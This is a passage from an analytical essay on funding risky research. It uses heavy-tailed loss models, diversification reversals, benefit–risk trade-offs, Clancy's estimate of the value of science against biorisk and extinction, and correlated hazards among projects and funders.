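which is more than 1 whenever λ + κ is below 1. The chance of severe harm can then rise without the help of an infinite mean. If κ is above 0, splitting raises it for any tail index below

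(1 − λ)/κ.

Splitting a fixed budget among more projects lowers the chance of severe harm only if the tail exponent α is above a certain limit. For a financial stake, the limit is 1. For research, it is 2 if a project's chance of triggering harm does not depend on its funding and the size of the harm grows with the square root of that funding. At α = 1.5, diversifying lowers an investor's chance of a severe loss, but splitting such research among ten projects instead of one multiplies the chance of severe harm by 1.8 and the expected harm by 3.2.

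Many real disasters have an index between 1 and 2. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, collect estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, and report that a Swiss regulatory document uses defaults between 1 and 2 for most major damage insurance. They also cite a study of more than 40,000 operational losses at banks, such as fraud and system failures. The estimated index was below 1 in six of the eight business lines, but significantly so in only two. An investor with losses like these cannot be sure whether spreading them helps. Whether the index is 0.9 or 1.2 matters much less for a research funder with κ at 0.5 and λ at 0, because splitting raises the chance of severe harm at either value.

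With milder tails, splitting funding among more projects can raise expected harm while lowering the chance of severe harm. If λ is 0, κ is 0.5 and α is 3, splitting it among ten projects still multiplies expected harm by 3.2 but cuts the chance of severe harm to about a third. A funder who judges by expected deaths would then reject the split, while one who considers only the chance of severe harm would accept it.

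### Adding full-size projects

If the foundation raises more money and funds additional projects at full size, nothing shrinks. Let each project have the same hazard q. One project avoids severe harm with probability 1 − q, and n independent projects all avoid it with probability (1 − q)^n. Hence

P(at least one severe harm) = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With a hazard of 0.1%, the chance grows as follows:

| Number of projects | Chance of at least one severe harm |
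|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Suppose each project independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm. With few projects, the chance of at least one severe harm grows almost in proportion to their number, because more than one is very unlikely. It passes 50% at 693 projects and then levels off toward 100%. The expected number of severe harms keeps growing in proportion to the number of projects. With 1,000 projects, the expected number is exactly one, and there is a 37% chance of no severe harms, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more.

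If the projects carry different risks, the funder multiplies their chances of avoiding severe harm to get the chance that none causes it. For example, one project with a 5% chance of severe harm and 99 projects with a 0.01% chance each give a 5.9% chance of at least one severe harm, most of it from the first project. The number of projects can therefore be a poor guide to a portfolio's risk.

If severe harm would come from a single finding that a small project is as likely to produce as a large one, splitting a budget among more projects raises the risk as much as adding full-sized projects does. Ten $1 million projects then have the same chance of causing severe harm as ten $10 million projects, although they cost a tenth as much. They are also riskier than a single $10 million grant, but a foundation that measures its exposure in dollars will treat the two as equal.

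This growth does not require a heavy tail. The formula contains only the chance of passing the threshold, so it would give the same answer if every severe accident killed exactly 2,000 people. Vincent's result that spreading any independent losses makes small losses more likely has a similar cause, since more projects give more opportunities for something to go wrong. If the harm each project can do does not shrink as projects are added, those opportunities also make losses above high thresholds more likely.

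The tail of the harm distribution determines how bad the worst harm will be. Suppose severe harm means more than 1,000 deaths, each project has a 0.1% chance of causing it, and the death toll follows a power law above that level. With 1,000 projects, the chance of at least one accident above 1,000 deaths is 63%, whatever the tail index α. The chance of one above 100,000 deaths is 9.5% if α = 0.5 but only about 0.01% if α = 2.

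Adding projects also raises the worst plausible death toll much faster when the tail is heavy. With 100 projects, there is a 9.5% chance of an accident that kills more than 1,000 people. With 1,000 projects, the death toll that has the same 9.5% chance of being exceeded rises to 100,000 if α = 0.5, but only to about 3,200 if α = 2. In general, multiplying the number of projects by ten multiplies this death toll by 10^(1/α).

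A funder should be careful about estimating total damage by multiplying the loss from one accident by the number of accidents. Chen, Embrechts and Wang's 2024 paper covers a random number of independent losses, which suits a funder who does not know how many accidents to expect. For Pareto losses with a tail index of 1 or less, the actual total is at least as likely to exceed any threshold as one loss multiplied by the same random number. Each new accident could cause a loss far larger than all the earlier ones, so multiplying tends to give too low a figure.

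### What a ceiling protects

Shareholders with limited liability can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so an investor who divides $10 million equally among ten ventures can lose at most $1 million on each. Losing more than $5 million requires at least six failures. If each venture has an independent 1% chance of losing everything, and otherwise loses nothing, the chance of six or more failures is about one in five billion. An investor who puts the full $10 million into one such venture has a 1% chance of losing more than $5 million.

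Some donors borrow this approach in *hits-based giving*, backing many long shots in the hope that a few great successes will make up for the failures. *Counterproductive Altruism* objects that if harm also has a heavy tail, donors cannot assume that the worst result of a project is zero. Investors in a failed start-up lose their stake, whereas a small research team can do damage far larger than its budget.

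The total damage still has a ceiling, but it is far above a threshold such as 1,000 deaths, so it doesn't prevent severe harm. Splitting a financial stake among ten projects cuts the worst loss from each to a tenth, but splitting a grant among ten indivisible findings doesn't reduce the worst case of any of them, and one is enough to pass the threshold. If each finding has a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people, the chance that at least one does is about 1%, whether the most that any of them could kill is 10,000 people or eight billion.

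The exponent κ determines how many projects a funder would have to split the money among before no single project could cause severe harm. If a project that receives all the money can do at most M units of harm, each of n equally funded projects can do at most M/n^κ. This is no more than the threshold for severe harm, x, once n^κ is at least M/x. Suppose M is 100 times x. If harm is proportional to funding (κ = 1), as with a financial stake, 100 projects are enough. If harm grows with the square root of funding (κ = 1/2), it takes 10,000. If funding does not affect the size of the harm (κ = 0), no number of projects is enough.

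## Weighing the odds of severe harm against expected benefit

Funding more full-size projects raises both the expected benefit and the chance of severe harm. Which grows faster depends mainly on how much each new project adds to what the others already achieve. The benefits of ten teams working on ten different diseases may add up, but if all ten work on the same disease, the tenth team probably adds much less than the first.

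The table compares these two patterns for projects that each have a 0.1% chance of causing severe harm. For diminishing returns, it assumes that total benefit grows with the square root of the number of projects. It shows all growth relative to a single project.

| Number of projects | Chance of at least one severe harm | Growth in that chance | Growth in benefit if benefits add up | Growth in benefit with diminishing returns |
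|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 10 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 9.5% | 95 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 63% | 632 times | 1,000 times | 32 times |

With 100 projects, severe harm is 95 times as likely as with one. Benefits that add up keep pace with this, but under diminishing returns the risk grows almost ten times as much as the benefit. (The gap between 95 and 100 is no gain in safety, because the expected number of severe harms still rises 100-fold.)

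More generally, suppose total benefit grows as n^β. As long as nq is small, the chance of severe harm is about nq, so the benefit per unit of risk is proportional to n^(β−1). As n grows, this ratio falls if β is below 1, stays level if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1, which can happen when projects make one another more useful.

Once nq is large, the chance of at least one severe harm levels off, so each further project eventually raises even a slowly growing benefit by a larger percentage than it raises the risk. If benefit grows with the square root of the number of projects, and each project has a 0.1% chance of severe harm, this begins at about 1,250 projects. That is little comfort, because by then the benefit is only 35 times that of a single project, while the chance of at least one severe harm is more than 700 times as high, at 71%.

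To decide how many projects to support, a funder has to measure benefit and harm in the same units. Knowing how fast each grows as she funds more projects is not enough. If the first project does a million times as much good as harm, many more may be worth funding even though each does less good than the last.

### When only the best result counts

Diminishing returns can arise simply because people use the best result and ignore the others. Suppose the foundation pays several teams to develop a vaccine against the same virus, and health services will adopt only the best one. Suppose also that the value of a vaccine follows a Pareto distribution, so that it exceeds v with probability v^(−index), where the index is the tail index of the benefits. The best of n vaccines will typically have about the value that one vaccine in n exceeds. Setting v^(−index) equal to 1/n gives

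v = n^(1/index).

The expected value of the best vaccine grows at about the same rate, provided that the index is above 1. In other words, β is 1/index. The table shows the exact growth in expected benefit when the foundation funds 100 teams instead of one:

| Tail index of the benefits | β | Growth in expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.2 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.9 times |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 19 times |
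| 1.1 | 0.91 | 63 times |

The case for funding many teams is stronger when the benefits have a heavier tail, which is the reasoning behind hits-based giving. But even at a tail index of 1.1, the expected benefit grows more slowly than the chance of severe harm, which rises 95-fold if each team has a 0.1% chance of causing it.

Chen and Wang cite research that found tail indices below 1 for the financial returns on some technological innovations. If the benefits of research had such a tail, even one project would have an infinite expected benefit, and weighing that benefit against the risk of harm would no longer be meaningful. But financial returns measure what an innovator earns, and the public's gain may have a different distribution.

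The harms still add up, because the public is exposed to accidents at all 100 laboratories even if health services use only the best vaccine. Duplicating hazardous research is therefore not worth the risk unless the foundation has good reason to expect that one result will be far better than the rest. Most portfolios include some projects that compete and others that serve different purposes.

### When harms add up

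If an accident in one project leaves the benefits of the others intact, the funder should support a project when the benefit it adds exceeds its expected harm plus its cost. The number of projects already funded matters only because it can change how much benefit a new project adds.

If benefits also add up, there is no best number of projects. Suppose each project saves ten lives on average and has a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people. Its expected harm is two deaths, so it saves a net eight lives on average. A funder who counts only expected lives would support 1,000 such projects if she could afford them, saving 8,000 lives on average, despite the 63% chance that at least one project kills 2,000 people.

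Diminishing returns give her a reason to stop. Suppose the first project's benefit is worth $10 million, total benefit grows with the square root of the number of projects, and each project has an expected harm of $500,000. (The cost of the grant can simply go into that figure.) The nth project adds about

$10 million / (2√n).

The expected benefit of adding one more project falls to $500,000 at n = 100, which equals the expected harm per project, so the funder should support 100 projects. If the expected harm is $1 million instead, the number drops to 25. With square-root benefits, doubling the harm cuts the best number of projects to a quarter, so an error in the estimate of harm has a large effect on the decision.

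### When one disaster cancels every benefit

Sometimes one project's accident does affect the others. A government might respond by closing down the whole field before any of the projects has paid off. In the extreme case, a single severe harm destroys the benefit of the entire portfolio, and the funder wants the number of projects that maximises

n^β × (1 − q)^n.

The first factor is the benefit if nothing goes wrong, and the second is the chance that nothing does. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives β/n = −ln(1 − q). For a small hazard, the right-hand side is close to q, so the best number of projects is

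n ≈ β/q.

With a 1% hazard, that is about 100 projects if benefits add up and about 50 if they grow with the square root. The table gives the expected benefit, where the benefit of one successful project is 1:

| Number of projects | Chance of no severe harm | Expected benefit if benefits add up | Expected benefit with square-root growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 61% | 30 | 4.3 |
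| 100 | 37% | 37 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 27 | 1.9 |

The formula allows more risk than it appears to. At the best number of projects, the chance of avoiding severe harm is about e^(−β), however small the hazard is. If benefits add up across projects (β = 1), a funder following the formula would accept a 63% chance of losing everything because the less likely good outcome is so large.

The formula also depends on an accurate estimate of the hazard, and underestimating it is much worse than overestimating it. Suppose the funder believes that q is 1% and supports 100 projects with additive benefits. If q is really 0.1%, she should have funded about 1,000, and her expected benefit is a quarter of what it could have been. If q is really 10%, she should have funded about ten, and her expected benefit is less than a thousandth of what it could have been.

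So far the disaster has destroyed only what the projects themselves would have produced. A catastrophe may also destroy things of value that exist already. Let V be their value, measured in units of one project's benefit. With additive benefits, the funder now maximises (V + n) × (1 − q)^n, and the best number becomes

n ≈ 1/q − V.

At a hazard of 1% per project, the funder should fund about 60 projects if V is 40, and none if V is 100 or more. If the catastrophe is the end of civilisation, V is enormous compared with the value of any research project, so the hazard q would have to be extremely small to justify funding even one.

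### Expected harm under a heavy tail

All these comparisons require expected harm to be finite. If harm follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, its mean is infinite, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of such harm makes a project's expected harm infinite. The funder would then have to reject every such project, however large its finite expected benefit, and could not rank two of them. If the expected benefit is also infinite, the difference between benefit and harm is undefined.

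Changing the utility function does not reliably solve the problem. Chen and Wang give the example of the St. Petersburg lottery, which has an infinite expected payoff although few people would pay more than $20 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm, which makes the lottery's expected utility finite. But it is easy to design a lottery with larger prizes whose expected utility is infinite even with logarithmic utility. In theory, a player should then prefer a tiny fraction of that lottery to any fixed sum.

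A ceiling on harm does give a finite answer. The expected loss is still the area under the curve of P(X > x), but if no loss can exceed M, the curve stops there. Up to 1 the probability is 1, which contributes 1. For α = 0.5, the rest is the integral of x^(−0.5) from 1 to M, which is 2√M − 2. The capped mean is therefore

2√M − 1.

A cap 100 times as high makes the expected harm about ten times as large. With lighter tails, the cap has much less influence:

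| Cap M | Expected loss, α = 0.5 | Expected loss, α = 1 | Expected loss, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 199 | 10.2 | 2.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 14.8 | 3.00 |
| 100,000,000 | 19,999 | 19.4 | 3.00 |

In practice, the cap depends on judgements that have little to do with the laboratory. Suppose the smallest accident kills one person and α is 0.5. If health services could always confine an outbreak to a region of eight million people, the expected toll would be about 5,700 deaths per accident. If an outbreak could reach all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be about 179,000. Counting people who would otherwise be born later raises the cap further.

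Raising the cap can greatly reduce the number of projects worth funding. In the earlier example, the foundation should support 100 projects when each has an expected harm of $500,000. If that figure assumes α = 0.5, raising the cap 100-fold increases the expected harm per project to about $5 million and reduces the best number of projects from 100 to one. Yet the chance that an accident kills more than 1,000 people is 3.2% under either cap.

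When analysts cannot rule out an infinite mean, Chen and Wang advise them to consider methods that use the ranking of observations instead of their averages. A funder can similarly use the chance that harm exceeds a fixed level.

### Limiting severe harm or maximising expected value

A funder who limits the chance of severe harm can decide differently from one who maximises expected value, and either may be the more cautious.

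The projects described earlier each save ten lives on average and have a 0.1% chance of killing 2,000 people. If the foundation accepts at most a 1% chance of severe harm from its whole portfolio, it can fund only ten of them. This limit is more cautious, but it saves about 7,900 fewer lives on average than funding all 1,000 projects would.

Now suppose that each project still saves ten lives on average, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. Its expected harm is 100 deaths, so a funder who maximises expected value would reject it. The 1% limit would allow 100 such projects, which on average would kill 10,000 people and save only 1,000. A limit on the chance of severe harm doesn't prevent this because it stays the same however far an accident goes past the threshold.

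The two approaches differ most when the worst outcomes account for most of the expected harm. If all severe harms were about the same size, a project's expected severe harm would be roughly proportional to its probability of causing such harm, and both approaches would at least rank equally useful projects in the same order. When the distribution of harms has a heavy tail, two projects can have the same chance of killing more than 1,000 people but very different expected death tolls.

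Which approach is better depends partly on what the funder can estimate. Maximising expected value uses all the information about the size of harm, but with a tail index of 0.5 the result depends heavily on a guess about the worst case. The limit avoids that guess. People also disagree on moral grounds, because a simple expected-value calculation treats a death the funder causes as exactly offset by a life she saves. Those who think causing a death is worse than failing to save a life can give harms extra weight in the calculation or set a limit that no benefit overrides.

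### A heavy tail of harmful projects

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways to do good, depends heavily on the claim that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea call this the Heavy Tail Hypothesis. They extend the arguments for it to a second heavy tail of projects that do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary bad ones.

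If Kokotajlo and Oprea are right, donors cannot judge a type of project by its successes. Suppose 999 projects out of 1,000 each do one unit of good, and the other does 2,000 units of harm. Together they do 1,001 more units of harm than good. A donor who examines 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing the harmful one. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore reject the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that the value of the best member of a class approximates the value of the whole class. They add that preventing a very harmful project can be one of the best things a donor does.

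One of their arguments starts from how charitable effects arise. The good done by handing out bed nets, for example, is the product of many quantities, such as the number of nets, the share that people use and the deaths each net prevents. A product of many independent factors tends towards a log-normal distribution, which has a much longer tail than a bell curve.

A product of positive numbers is always positive, so this argument yields a harmful tail only if at least one factor can be negative. That is plausible for research. The number of people who can use a new method multiplies its effect, and whether they are doctors or attackers determines whether that effect is good or bad. The argument supports very unequal outcomes, but not the infinite mean that the diversification reversal requires, because a log-normal distribution always has a finite mean.

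*Counterproductive Altruism* also points out that a project can crowd out a better one. If a donor had not taken up a cause, someone more competent might have done so and succeeded. The loss is then as large as the success would have been, so if the possible successes are heavy-tailed, the possible losses are too.

The average project can still do good even if projects sometimes crowd out other people's successes. If a project has a 10% chance of achieving a great success and a 2% chance of preventing someone else from achieving it, its expected value is 8% of the value of that success. Crowding out makes a project harmful on average only if the project is more likely to displace a success than to produce one. The loss is also limited to the value of the success that someone else would have had. The harm from an escaped pathogen has no such limit and can far exceed any good the research could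 have done.

One might also object that large outcomes always have many causes, so it is misleading to credit or blame a single donor for them. On this view, a donor is responsible for less of both the extreme benefits and the extreme harms. The objection is reasonable when a donor claims all the credit for a social movement, but it is weaker for research accidents. Many people may fail to contain an outbreak, but the outbreak would not have happened without the initial escape.

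The best-supported part of the argument is therefore that donors should examine both the small chance of extreme harm and the small chance of extreme benefit. How likely extreme harm is, and whether it outweighs the potential for extreme benefit, remains an empirical question for each kind of project.

### Clancy's estimate for science as a whole

Clancy tries to answer that question for science as a whole. He compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year, adding up everyone's welfare now and in the future. The pause eventually leaves people somewhat poorer and less healthy. It also delays the *time of perils* by a year. This is Clancy's term for a period when small groups can engineer new viruses and everyone faces an extra annual risk of death, d.

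He first illustrates the trade-off with a parent who cares equally about one child and one grandchild. The child is born just as the time of perils would begin, and the parent can delay that period by pausing science for a year. Without the pause, the child faces one more year with a probability d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefits of the extra year of science go only to the grandchild, because discoveries take decades to spread.

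A year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25%. Clancy measures welfare by the logarithm of income and sets the value of a year of healthy life at 2, so the gain is 0.0025/2, or about 0.125% of a lifetime's welfare. He also credits science with 56% of the yearly rise in life expectancy. That adds about 0.19 years to a life of 72.8 years, or 0.26%. The benefits equal the costs when

2d = 0.125% + 0.26%,

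so the break-even value of d is about 0.2% a year.

The full model uses longer delays and covers the whole population. Clancy assumes the time of perils starts in 15 years. He allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 for it to reach the average person, so most of the dangers arrive long before the benefits. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, for example because of advanced AI. This works like a discount rate, and he considers it conservative because it gives less weight to distant benefits.

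For d, he uses a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and biosecurity experts debated one another's estimates. The table shows how much good a dollar spent on science does under each forecast, as a multiple of the good done by giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year:

| Forecast | Extra annual risk of death | Simple health model | More realistic health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0% | 331 | 69 |
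| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

Science breaks even at an extra risk of 0.15% a year in the simple model and 0.13% in the more realistic one. The experts' forecast is equivalent to another pandemic with COVID-19's 2021 death toll every two and a half years, but is less than a third of either value.

The choice of health model affects the size of the benefit far more than the forecasts do. In the simple model, a year without science permanently lowers population growth, so the losses include people who are never born. The more realistic model keeps the number of births fixed and lets medical progress slow down. Clancy prefers it because it fits population forecasts better and depends less on the distant future.

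When the danger begins matters little. If the time of perils starts next year, the experts' figure in the simple model falls from 239 to 227. If it starts then and a pause cannot delay it, because scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, the figure rises to 305, since stopping science would lose the benefits without reducing the danger.

These multiples make improvements to science look extremely valuable. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Clancy imagined spending $1 billion a year to make science 10% more effective. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science, so the improvement would be like adding $36 billion. At $70 of social value per dollar, that comes to about $2.5 trillion a year. He made up the figures for illustration, and they apply only if faster science is good on balance. A programme that speeds up all science by 10% also speeds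 up dangerous discoveries, so each dollar spent on it would do more harm, as well as more good, than a dollar spent directly on research.

### The risk of extinction in Clancy's model

The model so far includes only deaths during the time of perils and assumes that civilisation survives. To account for extinction, Clancy also subtracts roughly the annual risk of extinction multiplied by the value of the future that would be lost. He measures that value in years of the present world's total welfare.

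In the more realistic health model, his break-even figures imply that a year of science is worth about 11 days of the whole world's present welfare on the superforecasters' forecasts, and about eight on the experts'. The superforecasters put the extinction risk at about 1 in 625,000 a year, which cancels the benefit only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare. The experts put it at about 1 in 4,375 a year, which cancels the benefit even if the future is worth only 95 years of present welfare.

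Many people would value the future at between 95 and 19,000 years, so their decision depends on whose forecast they believe. Discounting future welfare does not easily remove this dependence. Under Clancy's assumptions about growth, a discount rate of 1.4% a year makes the future worth about 95 years, so anyone who uses a lower rate would reject faster science on the experts' forecast.

Clancy puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters. One reason is that the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks of extinction. That suggests they understood the opposing arguments, though it doesn't prove that their forecasts were right. He also suspects that some experts are generally pessimistic. There is no obvious reason for AI to affect the risk from asteroids, yet the third of forecasters most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural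 disaster such as an asteroid would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third least worried about AI gave a 0.01% chance.

His evidence from past forecasts is weaker. Experts surveyed for a 2014 report estimated the probability that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates implied an average of 2.75 attacks, and apparently one occurred. But even if 2.75 was the correct average, the chance of one attack or none was 24%, assuming attacks were independent.

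Clancy then allows for two ways faster science might not increase the danger, even if the experts are right. He gives a 50% chance that the necessary discoveries already exist, and a 50% chance that faster science would reduce extinction risk by producing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

He declines to turn this into an expected value because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. On a rough calculation, though, the benefits of faster science equal its expected harm when the future is worth about 2,000 years of present welfare. This assumes that faster science adds the experts' extinction risk in that 6% of cases and has no effect on extinction in the rest. The break-even figure would be higher if faster science made extinction less likely in some of the other cases. Even so, a small chance that the pessimists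 are right greatly affects the decision of anyone who expects civilisation to last many thousands of years.

Clancy recommends separate policies for speeding up science and reducing risk, just as a government can cut taxes to promote growth while subsidising renewable energy. He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually obvious, such as research that makes pathogens more dangerous. His estimate of about 70 times the value of a cash gift is an average over all of science, most of which carries no such risk. A foundation considering ten hazardous projects therefore cannot assume that they do as much good as the average grant, and must estimate their hazards separately.

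## Shared causes of harm and separate funders

Most of the figures so far are based on the assumption that projects fail independently. If projects share a cause of failure, severe harm occurs less often but is greater when it does occur.

A simple model divides each project's hazard into two parts. Let q be the hazard that belongs to one project alone, and let c be the chance of a common event that makes every project cause severe harm. The foundation avoids severe harm only if the common event does not happen and all n projects also avoid their own accidents, so

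P(at least one severe harm) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n.

The table applies this to 50 projects that each have a total hazard of about 1%:

| Part of the hazard in common | Chance of at least one severe harm | Chance that all 50 cause severe harm | Expected number of harmful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (q = 1%, c = 0) | 39.5% | practically zero | 0.50 |
| Half (q = 0.5%, c = 0.5%) | 22.6% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
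| All (q = 0, c = 1%) | 1% | 1% | 0.50 |

Each project is about equally likely to cause harm in every row (in the middle row the probability is 1 − 0.995², or 0.9975%), so the expected number of harmful projects barely changes. But the harms cluster more from one row to the next. When at least one project causes harm, the average number of harmful projects is 1.3 in the first row, 2.2 in the second and 50 in the third.

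Suppose each harmful project kills 2,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths whether the hazards are independent or fully shared. If they are independent, the foundation has a 39.5% chance of causing deaths, usually 2,000, whereas a fully shared hazard gives it a 1% chance of causing 100,000. The chance of at least 10,000 deaths is 1% if the hazard is shared but only about 0.015% if the hazards are independent, because at least five projects would then have to cause harm separately.

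A limit on the chance of at least one severe harm does not reflect this difference. If these projects share their hazard completely, a foundation that accepts a 1% chance could fund one, 50 or 5,000 of them. The first project introduces the shared hazard, and each later one adds only the hazard specific to it.

### Where shared hazards come from

Laboratory accidents can share a cause, such as a bad batch of disinfectant or a drain that several laboratories use. For hazardous publication, the shared cause could be a cheaper way to synthesise DNA, which would let attackers use dozens of older papers that had seemed harmless. Capabilities spillover could come from a training method that many AI safety projects build on, and projects that test AI systems may all hire the same contractor.

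Most shared causes of harm would not make every project fail. Suppose a supplier has a 5% chance of shipping a bad batch of disinfectant, and each laboratory that uses a bad batch has a 20% chance of a severe accident. Each laboratory's hazard is still 1%, and the expected number of accidents among 50 laboratories is still 0.5. The chance of at least one accident is 5%, but a bad batch would cause about ten accidents. Several failures may also lead to only one disaster. For example, two laboratories that release the same virus in the same week may start a single epidemic.

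Projects with no physical connection can still be dependent from the funder's point of view, because she may be wrong about all of them for the same reason. Suppose she thinks the hazard of each project of a certain kind is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, with the same figure applying to all of them. The average is 1%, but the chance of at least one severe harm from 50 projects is 33%, compared with 39.5% if each were known to have a 1% hazard. If the first project causes severe harm, the probability that the hazard is 1.9% rises to 95%, and her estimate for each of the others should rise to 1.8%, which gives her a reason to re-examine the whole portfolio.

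### Heavy-tailed losses that depend on one another

The diversification reversal holds for independent Pareto losses with infinite mean but disappears if all the losses are always equal. Between these cases, the reversal depends on whether the projects share the event that triggers a loss or the size of the loss.

In the version of the theorem that Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved for triggering events, those events may depend on one another in any way. Take again a 1% chance of a triggering event, a tail index α of 0.5 and a threshold of 100, with the exposure split between two projects:

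| Arrangement | Chance of any harm | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One project at full size | 1% | 0.10% |
| Two halves, separate triggers | 2% | 0.14% |
| Two halves, one trigger, independent sizes | 1% | 0.14% |
| Two halves, one trigger, equal sizes | 1% | 0.10% |

Sharing a trigger halves the chance of any harm but barely changes the chance of a large one. A total loss above 100 still nearly always requires a single enormous loss, and two projects produce the same number of losses on average whether or not their accidents coincide. Sharing a drain therefore does little to reduce two laboratories' chance of passing a high threshold unless the sizes of their outbreaks are also correlated.

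The sizes of losses can also move in opposite directions. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved the reversal for losses with *weak negative association*, which means that learning that one loss is small never makes small values of the others more likely. They mention that innovation races can create this dependence among profits. A race to publish a dangerous method could do the same for harms, because the winner's paper causes most of the damage. Their proof for two losses is almost the same as in the independent case. When the second loss is too small to push the average past the threshold by itself, the first is at least as likely to be large as it was under independence, so the lower bound still holds.

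Positive dependence is a more realistic assumption for projects that share a cause of harm, but it is harder to analyse. Statisticians describe dependence with a *copula*, the joint distribution of several quantities after each is converted to its percentile rank. This separates how losses move together from how large each one is. *Fat tails and copulas*, a 2015 working paper from the University of Sydney, derives the tail index below which diversification stops helping. For very large losses, this threshold is 1 across wide classes of copulas, including some under which extreme losses tend to occur together. The threshold is the same for independent losses.

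That result holds only in the limit of very high thresholds. For exact Pareto losses, Chen, Hu and colleagues proved the reversal at every threshold under one kind of positive dependence, the Clayton copula. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, extended this to a family of models in which a common factor R multiplies every loss:

Xᵢ = R × Yᵢ.

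For laboratory escapes, Yᵢ could be the number of people infected before anyone notices, and R could reflect how badly health services everywhere cope. Suppose R follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, so that it exceeds r with probability 1/r, and is independent of the Ys. Given Y, a single loss RY exceeds x with probability Y/x, or with certainty if Y is larger than x. Its overall chance of exceeding x is therefore the average value of

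min(Y/x, 1).

When exposure is split, the weighted average of the Ys replaces Y. The function rises in a straight line and then goes flat, so applying it to that average gives a result at least as high as applying it to each Y and then averaging. If the Ys have the same distribution, splitting therefore never lowers the chance of exceeding x.

For example, suppose each Y is 2 or 18 with equal probability. A single loss exceeds 10 in 60% of cases. The average of two losses with independent Ys exceeds 10 in about 80%, because one Y of 18 brings the average of the Ys to at least 10. For thresholds above 18, splitting does not change the probability. Neither Y has a heavy tail or a large maximum, so a funder cannot rule out the reversal by showing that each laboratory's own mistakes are limited, since the heavy tail may lie in the world's response to those mistakes.

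Miao and colleagues proved that a common factor R always has this property if and only if the chance that R exceeds 1/u is a concave function of u (its graph never bends upwards). "Always" here means for every distribution of the Ys and every form of dependence between them. Pareto factors with α of 1 or less meet this condition, and no factor with a finite mean does.

Under some forms of positive dependence, the reversal no longer holds at every threshold. Miao and colleagues construct one in which two losses always fall in the same band, either the lowest 80% of possible values or the highest 20%, but are otherwise independent. With α = 1, the lower band runs from 1 to 5. The average of two losses exceeds 4.5 with probability 20.1%, compared with 22.2% for a single loss, so splitting helps at that threshold. It helps because losses within the lower band have a ceiling and a finite mean,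 and two of them rarely come close to the ceiling together. The reversal returns at thresholds in the upper band. The average exceeds 50 with probability 2.3%, compared with 2% for a single loss, so a foundation with a high threshold for severe harm would still do better with one project.

Positive dependence between losses can also lower the Value-at-Risk of a split portfolio. Miao and colleagues simulated 100 losses with a tail index of 0.8 and compared an equal split with a portfolio that had 95% of its exposure in one loss. Each portfolio had a lower Value-at-Risk when the losses were positively dependent, through a Clayton copula, than when they were independent. The equal split had the higher Value-at-Risk in both cases.

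For most of the copulas that Miao and colleagues treat, the exact results for Pareto losses hold only when Kendall's tau is below 1/3. Kendall's tau is a measure of rank correlation that is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses that always rise together. For two families of copulas, the results also hold under much stronger dependence, but only when the tail is very heavy. None of this work uses data on research accidents, so a funder would have to judge for herself what her projects have in common.

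### Funders that hold the same projects

Institutions can also create shared risks by diversifying. Suppose ten banks each have a loan portfolio with an independent 10% chance of losing $10 million, and a bank fails if it loses $3 million or more. If each bank keeps its own portfolio, it has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If each bank instead holds a tenth of every portfolio, it loses $1 million for each one that goes bad, so it fails only if at least three do. The chance of that is 7%, so each bank is safer, but because they all hold the same loans, they would all fail together.

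The expected number of failures drops from 1 to 0.7. Society is still worse off if the collapse of all ten banks does more than about 14 times the damage of one failure, as it might if nobody were left to lend. In *Diversification disasters*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011) analyse this conflict in a model of financial intermediaries. Depending on the distribution of the risks, the diversification that is best for each intermediary can be worse for society, which would do better with less risk-sharing and a lower chance of a massive collapse. They also derive the exact conditions under which restricting risk-sharing would help.

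Only part of the banking model applies to research. Suppose ten foundations each fund one project, then switch to each paying a tenth of the cost of all ten. The same laboratories do the same work, so the public faces the same chance of an outbreak. In the banking model, the extra damage comes from the collapse of the institutions, whereas most of the damage from an escaped virus doesn't depend on who paid for the work.

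Foundations do have reputations and endowments to lose, though. If ten foundations jointly fund a project that causes a disaster, all ten face the scandal instead of one, and all may withdraw from the field, leaving useful projects without money. Insurance pools can link their losses in a similar way. Joint funding may also weaken oversight, because a foundation that pays a tenth of the cost has less reason to inspect the drains and may assume that another foundation has done so.

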